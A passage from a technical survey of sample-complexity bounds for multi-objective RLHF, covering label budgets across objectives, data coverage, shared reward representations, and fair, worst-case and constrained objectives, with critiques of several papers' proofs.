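The sum above is then $\big(\sum_i (w_iC_i)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}/\sqrt N$, compared with $\sqrt m\sum_i w_iC_i/\sqrt N$ for an equal split.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal coverage, the first objective should get 81% of the comparisons, which makes the bound 13% lower than an equal split does. If the second objective's coverage coefficient is nine times the first's, the products $w_iC_i$ are equal and an equal split is best. An objective with little weight can therefore need many labels if its data cover the best policy poorly.

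The rule extends to labels with different prices. If a comparison on objective $i$ costs $c_i$, then $n_i$ should be proportional to $(w_iC_i/c_i)^{2/3}$, so an objective whose labels cost eight times as much should get a quarter as many. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar power law for computing budgets, in which the best number of responses to sample per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the compute needed to process a prompt relative to that needed to generate a response.

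The exponent becomes 1 if the developer relies on independent errors cancelling. The developer then minimises $\sum_i w_i^2C_i^2/n_i$, and the best $n_i$ is proportional to $w_iC_i$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal coverage, the split becomes 90% to 10%. Neither rule can be applied exactly in practice, because $C_i$ depends on the best policy, which the developer does not know when labelling starts.

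Developers can instead choose which labels to collect step by step. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate query, so labelling a pair on four objectives counts as four queries. The method keeps a coverage matrix for each objective, similar to $\Sigma$ in the estimation bounds but built from the policy's gradients. It prefers queries in directions that the labels for that objective have not yet covered, and those where the policy seems to conflict with that objective. A pair can therefore be worth labelling for harmlessness but not for helpfulness.

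They gave each method 1,800 labels in total and tested three language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. With two objectives, their method beat random selection by 0.24 to 1.35 points of average reward, on scores of about 10. With four or five objectives, the gains were 0.09 to 0.65 points on scores of about 70 to 80, and several were no larger than the variation between evaluation runs. The experiments used a different dataset for each number of objectives, so they don't show whether selection becomes less useful as objectives are added.

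### Coverage in several datasets

Each reward model learns only from comparisons for its own objective. The data for every objective with positive weight must therefore cover the best policy for weights $w$, and good coverage in the pooled data is not enough.

Helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons collected on different prompts illustrate the problem. Suppose half of the prompts in use are ordinary requests and half are dangerous ones, and the model can either answer in detail or refuse. One feature marks a detailed answer to an ordinary request, another marks a detailed answer to a dangerous one, and refusals have neither. The best policy answers the ordinary requests and refuses the others, so its average features are $(½, 0)$. Annotators always compare a detailed answer with a refusal, but 99% of the helpfulness comparisons concern ordinary requests and 99% of the harmlessness comparisons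 concern dangerous ones. The two covariance matrices are

$$\Sigma_{\text{help}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{harm}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

With refusal as the reference point, the coverage coefficient of the best policy is $0.5/\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.5$ for helpfulness and $0.5/\sqrt{0.01}=5$ for harmlessness, so the equally weighted average is 2.75. If both datasets contained the two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, both coefficients would be 0.71. The mismatch makes the bound 3.9 times as large, and the developer needs about 15 times as many comparisons to make up for it.

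The harmlessness model's estimates in this example are very uncertain for ordinary requests, so a pessimistic learner may refuse requests that are safe. If the harmlessness data contained no ordinary requests, the coefficient would be infinite, however many comparisons the developer had in total. Labelling the same pairs on every objective removes the mismatch.

Even if each dataset covers the best policy for its own objective, the data may not cover the best policy for a weighted combination of objectives. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have values of (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). Suppose annotators compare only A with C, on both objectives. The data cover A, the best response for the first objective, and C, the best for the second. But B is the best response for equal weights, and no comparison involves it. If the three responses share no features, the coefficient of B is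 infinite in both datasets.

### One set of weights or all of them

Developers often want to adjust the weights after collecting the data. The confidence sets for the rewards do not depend on the weights, so if all $m$ sets contain the true parameters, the bound holds for every $w$ at once. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) uses the same argument in supervised learning, where bounds on the error for each objective imply bounds for all weighted sums. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that such bounds do not depend on how the model was trained.

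A guarantee for each fixed weighting $w$ is weaker than a guarantee for all $w$ at once. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, explains that the datasets on which the weaker guarantee fails may differ for each $w$. Suppose there are 20 weightings, and the guarantee for each fails on a separate 5% of datasets. Each weighting's guarantee holds with probability 0.95, but on every dataset one of the 20 fails. A developer who looks at the trained policies before choosing the weights might choose the weighting whose guarantee fails.

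Serving all weights also requires more coverage, because the best policy changes with $w$. In the example with A, B and C, each response is best for some weights, so the data for both objectives must cover all three.

A split of the budget that suits one weighting can be poor for another. With equal coverage, the best split for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the second objective only 19% of the comparisons. If the developer later reverses the weights, the bound is 78% larger than for the original weights, and 55% larger than an equal split would have given.

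Cancellation between errors cannot remove the factor $\sqrt m$ from a guarantee for all weights, because one objective may have all the weight, leaving no other errors to cancel with. If $N$ comparisons are divided among $m$ objectives in advance, at least one objective receives at most $N/m$ of them. If the rewards are unrelated, Zhu and colleagues' single-objective lower bound applies with $n=N/m$, so the loss can be of order $\Lambda\sqrt{md/N}$ whatever method the learner uses.

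### Rewards that share features

Unrelated rewards are the worst case, because when rewards have something in common, comparisons on one objective can help the learner estimate another. In their paper on multi-party learning, Zhong and colleagues assume that every reward depends on the same $r$ combinations of the $d$ features, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The parameters of reward $i$ are $\theta_i^*=U\alpha_i$, where the $d\times r$ matrix $U$ is common to all rewards and $\alpha_i$ contains $r$ numbers specific to reward $i$. The learner estimates $U$ and every $\alpha_i$ by maximum likelihood on all the data.

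Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward satisfies

$$\lVert\hat\theta_i-\theta_i^*\rVert_{\Sigma_i} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}+\frac{dr^2\log d+r\log(m/\delta)}{mn}}.$$

This replaces the $\sqrt{d/n}$ from fitting each objective separately. The large dimension $d$ now appears only in the second term, which is divided by the total number of comparisons, $mn$, because all the data help to estimate $U$.

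The proof first bounds the total squared error over all the rewards. There are $mr$ numbers to estimate in the $\alpha_i$ and about $rd$ in $U$, so this total is of order $(mr+rd\log d)/n$. If the total is small, the estimated $U$ must be close to the true one, by a standard result on how errors in a matrix affect the space its columns span. The last step fits the $r$ numbers for each reward inside the estimated space, which adds an error of only about $\sqrt{r/n}$. The larger $r^2/n$ in the theorem comes from the error in $U$, since some of the shared directions may appear only weakly in the rewards.

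The shared-representation bound improves on separate fits only when there are many rewards. If we ignore constants and the $\log(m/\delta)$ term and set $d=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $r=2$, a separate fit gives a bound of 0.1 for any $m$, while the shared representation gives 0.22 with 4 rewards, 0.098 with 20, 0.047 with 100 and 0.024 with 1,000. Zhong and colleagues say that the improvement requires $r^2$ to be much smaller than both $m$ and $d$. Shared representations are therefore more promising for large numbers of users or groups than for a handful of objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

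The theorem also requires every party's comparisons to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply when helpfulness and harmlessness prompts are distributed differently. The data must cover every direction in feature space, and each of the $r$ shared directions must matter for enough of the parties. Zhong and colleagues write that order $r^2$ samples can be enough to learn an individual reward, but their theorem requires $n$ to be much larger than $d+\log(m/\delta)$. The shared representation therefore reduces the error, but each party must still contribute at least $d$ comparisons.

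Their Theorem 5 turns this estimate into a bound on the loss of a pessimistic policy when the objective is the sum of the parties' rewards:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le c\,m\,C^*\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}+\frac{dr^2\log d+r\log(m/\delta)}{mn}}.$$

Here $C^*$ is the best policy's largest coverage coefficient across the parties' datasets. The factor $m$ comes from summing the rewards without dividing by $m$, and it disappears if the objective is their average. Zhong and colleagues argue that learning for several parties needs more data than learning for one partly because errors accumulate across parties. For a plain sum, this part of the difference comes only from the scale of the objective. Every party's data must still cover the best policy, although averaging the coefficients would give a tighter bound than taking their maximum.

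Related work uses similar assumptions for different goals. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) learns one reward for each user, using a shared low-dimensional representation. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) adds a common feature extractor to MaxMin-RLHF, which it criticises for treating the preferences of different groups as unrelated.

Low-rank rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when there are many users. *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards* (2022) studies sequential problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the table of all users' rewards has low rank. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $m$ users, the total number of samples falls from order $mSA$ to order $m+SA$, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 users and 10,000 state-action pairs, $mSA$ is 10 million and $m+SA$ is 11,000.

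### Learning the weights from preferences

The bounds so far assume that the developer knows the weights. Xiong and Singh propose estimating them from how often people report each objective in their preferences. If $k$ independent reports each name objective $i$ with probability $w_i$, the absolute errors in the estimated weights add up to at most about $\sqrt{m/k}$ on average. When every reward lies between 0 and $B$, these errors add at most about $B\sqrt{m/k}$ to the loss, so the number of reports has to grow in proportion to $m$ to keep this bound constant. With four objectives, 10,000 reports and $B=1$, the bound is 0.02.

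In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume that annotators give overall verdicts based on a weighted sum of $m$ values. They claim that order $m\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to recover the Pareto front to within $\epsilon$, and that order $m/\epsilon^2$ are necessary.

They describe the task as inferring unknown rewards for several objectives, but in their proofs the learner knows the value of every trajectory on every objective. Only the $m$ weights are unknown, and the learner estimates them by logistic regression. Knowing the values, the learner could work out the Pareto front without any comparisons. The claimed rate therefore does not apply to learning $m$ rewards, which involve $md$ unknown parameters when the features are unrelated.

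The proof of the upper bound also contains a gap. It shows that an error of $\epsilon'$ in the average loss requires order $m/\epsilon'^2$ comparisons, and that the error in the weights is then of order $\sqrt{\epsilon'}$. An error of $\epsilon$ in the weights therefore requires $\epsilon'=\epsilon^2$ and order $m/\epsilon^4$ comparisons, not $m/\epsilon^2$, which is 100 times as many for $\epsilon=0.1$. The usual analysis of maximum likelihood does give a rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ for this regression, with the $m$ known values as features, if the comparisons cover all $m$ directions well.

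Cherukuri and Lala also want to recover the whole range of weights that annotators use. They guarantee that every estimated weight vector is close to a true one, but not that every true one is close to an estimate. A learner that returned a single correct weight vector would satisfy this guarantee and might find only one point on the front. Their proof relies on fitting separate estimates to subsets of the data that cover the extreme weightings, which may require about $1/\epsilon^{m-1}$ estimates. For $m=4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ this is 1,000 estimates, but the stated number of comparisons does not increase with the number of estimates.

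The lower bound uses $m$ trajectories, each worth 1 on its own objective and 0 on all others. The learner has to tell apart two weight vectors that differ by a small angle $\epsilon$. Only comparisons between the first two trajectories reveal much about which vector is correct, and these make up a fraction $1/(m-1)$ of the data. Their scarcity produces the factor $m$, so a learner that could choose its comparisons would avoid it. Although the construction shows that the weights are hard to estimate, it does not show that the Pareto front is hard to recover, because all $m$ trajectories are Pareto optimal under both weight vectors.

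### Known rewards and unknown dynamics

Much slower growth with $m$ is possible when the learner knows the rewards exactly but does not know how the environment responds to its actions. Wang studies this problem for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner can ask a simulator for the next state after any action in any state. From one dataset, it must produce a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for every set of weights that adds up to 1. Wang proves that the number of simulator queries this takes is, up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities,

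$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\log(em)\},$$

where $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. The result includes a matching lower bound and holds when $\epsilon$ is small relative to $H$. With 100 states, going from 4 objectives to 1,000 multiplies the last factor by 3.3. It would stop growing only at about $10^{43}$ objectives.

The logarithm comes from approximating the weighted sum $r_w$ by the average of a moderate number of rewards drawn at random with probabilities $w_i$. With 1,000 state-action pairs, some average of 415 rewards, with repetitions allowed, is within 0.1 of $r_w$ at every pair, however large $m$ is. There are at most $m^{415}$ such averages, and the bound depends on the logarithm of their number, which is proportional to $\log m$. Wang combines approximations of increasing accuracy so that this step does not worsen the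 dependence on $\epsilon$. The limit of $S$ applies because a learner with enough data about the transitions can plan for any bounded reward.

Earlier bounds grew in proportion to $m$, because they covered the set of possible weights with a fine grid, and the size of such a grid is exponential in $m$. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, consider an online version in which an adversary announces new weights before each of $T$ episodes of $H$ steps. They measure regret against the best policy for each episode's weights, and their algorithm achieves a regret of order

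$$\sqrt{\min\{m,S\}\,H^2SAT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also state a lower bound of the same order for large $T$. Going from 4 objectives to 100 multiplies this regret by 5 if there are at least 100 states.

Wu, Braverman and Yang also state a lower bound proportional to $\min\{m,S\}$ for exploration, in which the learner collects data before it sees any weights. This seems hard to reconcile with logarithmic growth, although the two papers give the learner different access to the environment. Wang argues that the proof of the exploration bound is flawed because, when the weights add up to 1, all the actions in its construction have weighted values within $2\epsilon/m$ of each other, so a learner cannot lose much by choosing the wrong one. This objection does not concern the regret bound.

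These results measure how hard the dynamics are to learn, and a single observation of what follows an action is useful for every objective. A preference label on harmlessness, however, gives no information about helpfulness unless the two rewards are related. When a language model's whole response counts as one action, there are no dynamics to learn, and a learner with known rewards would need no data. Wu, Braverman and Yang treat the rewards as known because, they say, rewards are relatively easy to estimate. This is plausible when the learner observes a numerical reward for every objective after each action, but not when people have to compare responses on one objective at a time. An agent that acts in an unfamiliar environment and learns its rewards from people would need both kinds of data. The data on the environment could grow with $\log m$, but the number of labels would grow in proportion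 to $m$ if the rewards were unrelated.

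## Fair, worst-case and constrained objectives

In a weighted sum, a large gain on one objective can make up for a serious failure on another. Suppose one response has a value of 1 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, and a second has 0.5 on both. With equal weights the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.5, so the sum favours the response that does badly on harmlessness. Xiong and Singh object to linear sums for this reason. A developer could raise the weight on harmlessness, but the weight needed depends on which responses are available. The alternatives are to use a rule that rewards balance or set a minimum value for some objectives. How much data these alternatives need depends on how sensitive they are to reward errors and whether they need a zero point for each reward.

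### Rules that reward balance

Let $v_1,\dots,v_m \ge 0$ be the values on the $m$ objectives. The worst-case objective is $\min_i v_i$, which Chakraborty and colleagues use in MaxMin-RLHF. The Nash product is $\prod_i (v_i - v_i^0)$, where the zero point $v_i^0$ is the least that is acceptable on objective $i$. Both are related to the power mean,

$$M_p(v) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

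At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. With equal weights and zero points of 0, the geometric mean orders values as the Nash product does. As $p$ goes to $-\infty$, it becomes the minimum.

Zhong and colleagues take the unweighted form of this family from welfare economics, where it follows from six axioms. One axiom is that raising one party's value must not make the outcome worse, and another favours transfers from a better-off party to a worse-off one. Within the family, only the Nash product gives the same choice when one party's reward is multiplied by a positive constant, and only the sum does so when a constant is added to one party's reward. The rules may often agree in practice. In an experiment by Bakker and colleagues that Zhong and colleagues cite, all three rules gave similar average ratings and similar outcomes for the people who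 dissented most. Zhong and colleagues attribute this similarity to the particular data.

A developer can apply a non-linear rule to each response or to the policy's average values. For example, if the rule takes the minimum and two responses have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), each response scores 0, and so does every policy that chooses between them. An even mixture has average values of (0.5, 0.5), so it scores 0.5 when the rule applies to the policy's averages. Zhong and colleagues apply their rules to the response for each prompt, while Xiong and Singh apply theirs to the policy's average values. The second approach counts a policy as balanced even if it is helpful only on half of its prompts and harmless only on the other half.

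Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, $v_i^{\max}$, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_i\; w_i\big(v_i^{\max} - V_i(\pi)\big).$$

Tchebycheff scalarisation can select compromises that a weighted sum cannot. In the earlier example with values (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), weights of 0.3 and 0.7 select a 70–30 mixture of the two responses, which no weighted sum singles out. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the shortfall, so the rule needs no zero point. But the developer has to estimate $v_i^{\max}$, which requires data that cover the best policy for each objective separately.

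### Sensitivity to reward errors

The argument behind the $2\varepsilon$ bound works for any rule. If errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the values change a policy's score by at most $\kappa\varepsilon$, the policy with the highest learned score has a true score at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$ below the best. The table gives the largest possible change in score for each rule when all values lie between 0 and $B$. It also shows how the score changes with two equally weighted objectives when the first value rises from 0 to 0.01 and the second stays at 1.

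| Rule | Change in the example | Largest change for errors up to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.005 | $\varepsilon$ |
| Power mean, $p=1/2$ | 0.053 | no fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
| Geometric mean | 0.1 | no fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
| Nash product, zero points known | 0.01 | $mB^{m-1}\varepsilon$ |
| Power mean, $p=-1$ | 0.020 | $\varepsilon/\min_i w_i$ |
| Minimum | 0.01 | $\varepsilon$ |

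The minimum is as stable as the weighted sum, but its bound depends only on the largest error. With errors of 0.05 and 0.3, the bound on the loss is 0.6, compared with 0.15 for a weighted sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For Tchebycheff scalarisation the bound is $4\max_i w_i\varepsilon_i$, which is 0.18 with the same errors and weights. The factor is 4 instead of 2 because each $v_i^{\max}$ is also an estimate.

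The power mean $M_p$ changes with $v_i$ at a rate of $w_i(M_p/v_i)^{1-p}$. For $p$ between 0 and 1, this rate grows without limit as $v_i$ approaches zero while the other values stay positive. For negative $p$, the mean approaches zero along with $v_i$, and the rate never exceeds $w_i^{1/p}$. The rules most sensitive to errors in $v_i$ near zero are therefore those from the geometric mean up to, but not including, the weighted sum.

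For example, let $p=1/2$, and let response A have values (0, 1) and response B have values (0.3, 0.3). A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.3. If the first reward model overrates A by 0.01, A's learned score is 0.3025, so the learner picks A and loses 0.05, five times the error. When a value is near zero, an error of $\varepsilon$ changes the score by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the change shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the change takes 16 times as many comparisons.

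The problem disappears if every value is at least some $a>0$, because $\kappa$ is then at most $(B/a)^{1-p}$. With $p=1/2$, $a=0.1$ and $B=1$, this bound is about 3.2. A developer could ensure this by adding a constant to every reward, but that changes which policies the rule prefers. With a large enough constant, the power mean behaves almost like the weighted sum.

### The Nash product and its zero points

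Zhong and colleagues take the worst possible response to each prompt as the zero point, $r_i^0(x)=\min_y r_i(x,y)$, and maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\prod_{i=1}^m\big(r_i(x,\pi(x)) - r_i^0(x)\big)$$

over deterministic policies. The learner fits the rewards with a shared representation and then chooses a policy by pessimism. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

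$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le c\,m\,C^*\,\varepsilon_{\text{sh}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sh}}$ is the square-root expression from their Theorem 1, which bounds the parameter error for a shared representation of dimension $r$. The bound has the same form as the one for a plain sum in their Theorem 5, but $C^*$ has a different meaning. For a sum, it measures how well each party's data cover the best policy. For the Nash product, the data must also cover the policy that always gives the worst response for party $i$, under both the true reward and the pessimistic estimate.

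The extra coverage is necessary because an error in the zero point can change the choice. Suppose response A is better than the worst response by 4 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and B is better by 2 and 1.8. The product is 4 for A and 3.6 for B, so A is the right choice. If the learner underestimates the worst value on the first objective by 1, the products become 5 and 5.4, and it picks B. Preference data may contain few responses as bad as the worst one, because the data often come from a competent reference model.

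The proof assumes more coverage than necessary because it bounds the error on the best policy and the error on the zero point separately, then adds them. Only the difference between the two errors matters, so direct comparisons between the best and worst responses would be enough, even if the data did not determine either reward on its own.

Zhong and colleagues suggest using the reference policy's reward as the zero point instead, since the data are more likely to cover it. But the factors in the product can then be negative. A response that is worse than the reference by 1 on one objective and by 2 on the other has a product of 2, while one that is better by 0.5 on both has a product of 0.25. The learner must therefore exclude responses that fall below the zero point on any objective, and it can check this only with the learned rewards.

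The constant $c$ in Theorem 2 also includes a factor that grows exponentially in $m$. The proof replaces the true factors with the pessimistic ones one at a time, and each step leaves $m-1$ other factors. These contribute $G^{m-1}$, where $G$ is the largest possible reward gap, which is 64 for $G=4$ and $m=4$. Part of this growth reflects the scale of the product, which can be as large as $G^m$, but actual products may be much smaller than that. With $G=1$ and eight objectives, a policy that achieves half of the range on each has a product of 0.004, while an error of 0.01 per objective gives a bound of 0.08. The geometric mean of the same values is 0.5, and these errors change it by about 0.01.

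Theorem 3 gives a lower bound for the Nash product. If $r>6$, $C\ge 2$ and $n$ is at least a constant times $rC^2$, then for some choice of features every method loses at least

$$c\,C\,m\sqrt{\frac rn}$$

on the hardest problem with $C^*\le C$. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that learning for several parties needs more data. The construction gives all $m$ parties the same reward function and uses Zhu and colleagues' hardest single-objective problem for each. If the best response is worth $R$ to everyone and the learner's response is worth $\Delta$ less, the loss is $R^m-(R-\Delta)^m\approx mR^{m-1}\Delta$. The proof treats $R^{m-1}$ as a constant. For $R=0.5$, however, $mR^{m-1}$ falls from 1 with two parties to 0.06 with eight.

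The proof also uses the single-party bound for $n$ comparisons, although all $mn$ of the learner's comparisons concern the same reward. With $mn$ in place of $n$, the construction supports a bound that grows as $\sqrt m$ instead of $m$, again for constant $R^{m-1}$. Since the parties agree completely, the theorem does not measure the loss from balancing conflicting objectives.

### The factor m in the worst-case bound

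For the worst-case objective, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\min_i\big(r_i(x,\pi(x))-r_i^0(x)\big)$, Theorem 6 gives the same bound of $c\,m\,C^*\varepsilon_{\text{sh}}$ and requires the same coverage of the worst policies. The factor $m$ is surprising, since a minimum changes by at most the largest single error. Zhong and colleagues prove this property in the appendix as Lemma 5 and use it to bound the loss by the largest error, averaged over prompts. They then replace the largest of the $m$ errors with their sum, which introduces the factor.

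Replacing the maximum is unnecessary. With the maximum, the bound depends on $m$ only through $\varepsilon_{\text{sh}}$ and the worst coverage among the objectives. With eight objectives, the extra factor from the replacement makes it look as if the developer needs 64 times as many comparisons per objective.

Another step does not hold in general. The proof moves the absolute value outside the average over prompts, which assumes that errors on different prompts cancel in a minimum as they do in a sum. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and the first reward is 0.1 too high on the first prompt and 0.1 too low on the second, so its average error is zero. Suppose also that the second reward is accurate. If the first objective is by far the lowest on the first prompt and the second objective is by far the lowest on the second, the learned worst-case value is still 0.05 too high. The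 proof of Theorem 2 contains a similar step. Computing the coverage coefficient for each prompt and then averaging repairs both proofs, but requires broader data coverage. In the earlier example with features of $(1,1)$ on half of the prompts and $(1,-1)$ on the other half, the data would have to cover both directions instead of only the first.

A worst-case objective can achieve little even when the estimation error is small. Zhong and colleagues also consider people whose preferences fit no reward function, and they judge a policy by how often its responses are preferred to others. Suppose each of four people has a different favourite among four responses and always prefers it to the rest. Under any policy, at least one person will prefer their favourite to the policy's response at least 75% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats when preferences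 are averaged over people. Their error bound for this goal (Theorem 8) shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the number of people only through a logarithm.

### Reaching a target set by projection

Non-linear rules are also harder to optimise. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum has a simple formula in terms of the best policies for the single objectives, but no such formula exists when a power mean applies to the policy's average values. Xiong and Singh replace the non-linear problem with a series of weighted sums. They first define the target set

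$$W = \big\{z\in\mathbb{R}^m_{\ge0} : M_p(z)\ge c\big\},$$

which contains all combinations of values that score at least $c$. This set is convex for $p\le1$. Let $S(\pi)$ be the vector with entries $V_i(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the divergence is averaged over prompts. The aim is to minimise $D(\pi)$, the Euclidean distance from $S(\pi)$ to $W$. Each round of the method has four steps:

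1. Use the current direction, a vector of non-negative numbers, as weights, and find the best KL-penalised policy for the weighted sum of the learned rewards.
2. Estimate this policy's value on each objective.
3. Average these values with those from all earlier rounds.
4. Find the point of $W$ closest to the average. The direction from the average to this point gives the next weights.

After $T$ rounds the method returns an equal mixture of the $T$ policies.

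Suppose the only responses are A with values (1, 0) and C with values (0, 1), there is no KL penalty, and the target is an average of at least 0.5 on each objective. If the first weights favour A, the first average is (1, 0). The closest point of the target set is (1, 0.5), so the next direction is (0, 1) and the second policy gives C. The average is now (0.5, 0.5), so the even mixture of the two policies meets the target, and neither step optimised the minimum of the two values directly.

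The method can also serve several groups that weigh the objectives differently. For consensus, the target is the set of values that satisfy every group. Xiong and Singh prove in Theorem 5.1 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mixture $\tilde\pi_T$ satisfies

$$D(\tilde\pi_T)-D(\pi^*) \le \frac{m^{3/2}\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}\cdot\tilde O\Big(\mathrm{poly}\big(e^{B'},\,(\min_i\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_i)+1/n)^{-1}\big)\Big) + \tilde O\Big(\frac{B\sqrt m}{\sqrt T}\Big).$$

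Here $B'$ bounds the length of the reward parameters, $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix for objective $i$, and $B$ is the largest reward. The first term is the estimation error, and the second is the optimisation error from stopping after $T$ rounds.

The condition on the smallest eigenvalue is demanding because it requires the data for every objective to cover every direction in feature space, even though the method fits the rewards pessimistically. Pessimism protects only the weighted sum in each round, while the distance depends on the value of each objective separately. The smallest eigenvalue is at most $4/d$ when feature vectors have length at most 1, and the proof contains its inverse square. With $d=100$ this contributes a factor of at least 625, so the $\sqrt d$ in the stated bound understates how the bound grows with the number of features. If the data miss one direction, the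 bound grows with $n$.

Theorem 5.2 covers a different goal, in which each group has its own target set and the method minimises a weighted power mean of the squared distances to these sets, with an exponent $q\ge1$. The estimation term is also proportional to the number of groups. The optimisation term decreases only as $T^{-1/(2q)}$, so halving it when $q=2$ requires 16 times as many rounds.

### Where the factor $m^{3/2}$ comes from

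As the number of objectives rises from 2 to 8, $m^{3/2}$ rises eightfold. The developer needs 64 times as many comparisons per objective to offset this, and 256 times as many in total.

The proof gets $m^{3/2}$ by adding up the estimation errors of all $m$ objectives, which contributes a factor of $m$, and then multiplying by the sum of the direction's coordinates, which can be as large as $\sqrt m$ when the direction has Euclidean length 1. The last line of the proof has $m$, but the lines before it lead to $m^{3/2}$.

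If the estimated value of each of the $m$ objectives is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the estimated vector of values is within $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon$ of the true one in Euclidean distance. The estimated distance to the target set is then off by at most the same amount, so a policy that minimises it is at most $2\sqrt m\,\varepsilon$ farther from the set than the best policy. Going from 2 to 8 objectives doubles this bound, and four times as many comparisons per objective offset the increase. The Euclidean distance contributes only the factor $\sqrt m$, since the bound would be $2\varepsilon$ if distance meant the largest difference on any objective.

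For an equally weighted sum, even the factor of $\sqrt m$ comes only from measuring the distance to the target set instead of the shortfall in the sum, since the distance is $\sqrt m$ times the shortfall.

A small distance does not always mean a small loss in the original score. With $p=1/2$, equal weights and $c=0.3025$, the point (0, 1) is at most 0.01 from the target set, but its score is 0.25, which is 0.0525 below $c$. The theorem has the same form for every $p$ because it measures loss as a distance, but converting that distance into a score brings back the score's sensitivity near zero.

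If $c$ is too low, the method may stop at a policy that could still improve. If it is too high, minimising the distance is no longer the same as maximising the score. Suppose the options have values (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.9), and the developer wants the highest minimum but sets $c=1$. The second option is closer to the target set, although its minimum is lower. For the worst-case objective, Xiong and Singh prove that a policy at the smallest possible distance loses at most $(\sqrt m+1)|c^*-c|$, where $c^*$ is the highest minimum that any policy can achieve. With four objectives and $c$ wrong by 0.1, the loss is at most 0.3.

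### Experiments with the projection method

Xiong and Singh tested a practical version on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained one policy each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using existing reward models, and ran the projection method for seven rounds. In each round they used Shi and colleagues' decoding method to combine the trained policies instead of training a new policy. The table gives the distance from the target set for $p=1/2$ (lower is better), both for this procedure and for a single use of the decoding method at fixed weights.

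| Weights (harmlessness, other objective) | Helpfulness: projection | Helpfulness: fixed weights | Humour: projection | Humour: fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

Projection helped greatly with harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour it made almost no difference for three of the five weightings. Training directly on the power mean of the rewards did much worse, with distances between 0.56 and 2.41. The power mean requires non-negative rewards, so this baseline replaced negative ones with zero. Xiong and Singh suspect that responses with negative rewards then provided no training signal.

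For the worst-case objective, they concluded that projection performed better than MaxMin-RLHF. This held for harmlessness and helpfulness, where the lower of the two values was 0.034 for projection and −0.135 for MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, however, MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum, at 1.146 compared with 1.097. With two groups that used different rules, projection came closer to consensus than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings.

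These experiments test the method but not the bound. The same reward models guided training and scored the results, so errors in the rewards could not show up. All the tests used two objectives, and none varied the number of comparisons. The practical version of the method also averages directions instead of values, which the theorem does not cover. Even for the version it does cover, with two objectives and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimisation term would be about 1.07 after seven rounds.

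### Constraints

A developer may prefer to maximise one objective and require a minimum on another, for example to maximise safety among policies that are helpful enough. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study the problem

$$\max_\pi\; V_1(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_2(\pi)\ge J_{\min}.$$

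The analysis assumes linear rewards and $n$ pairs of responses from the reference policy, with each pair labelled once by each of two sources. The constraint holds on average over prompts, so it does not rule out bad responses to particular prompts.

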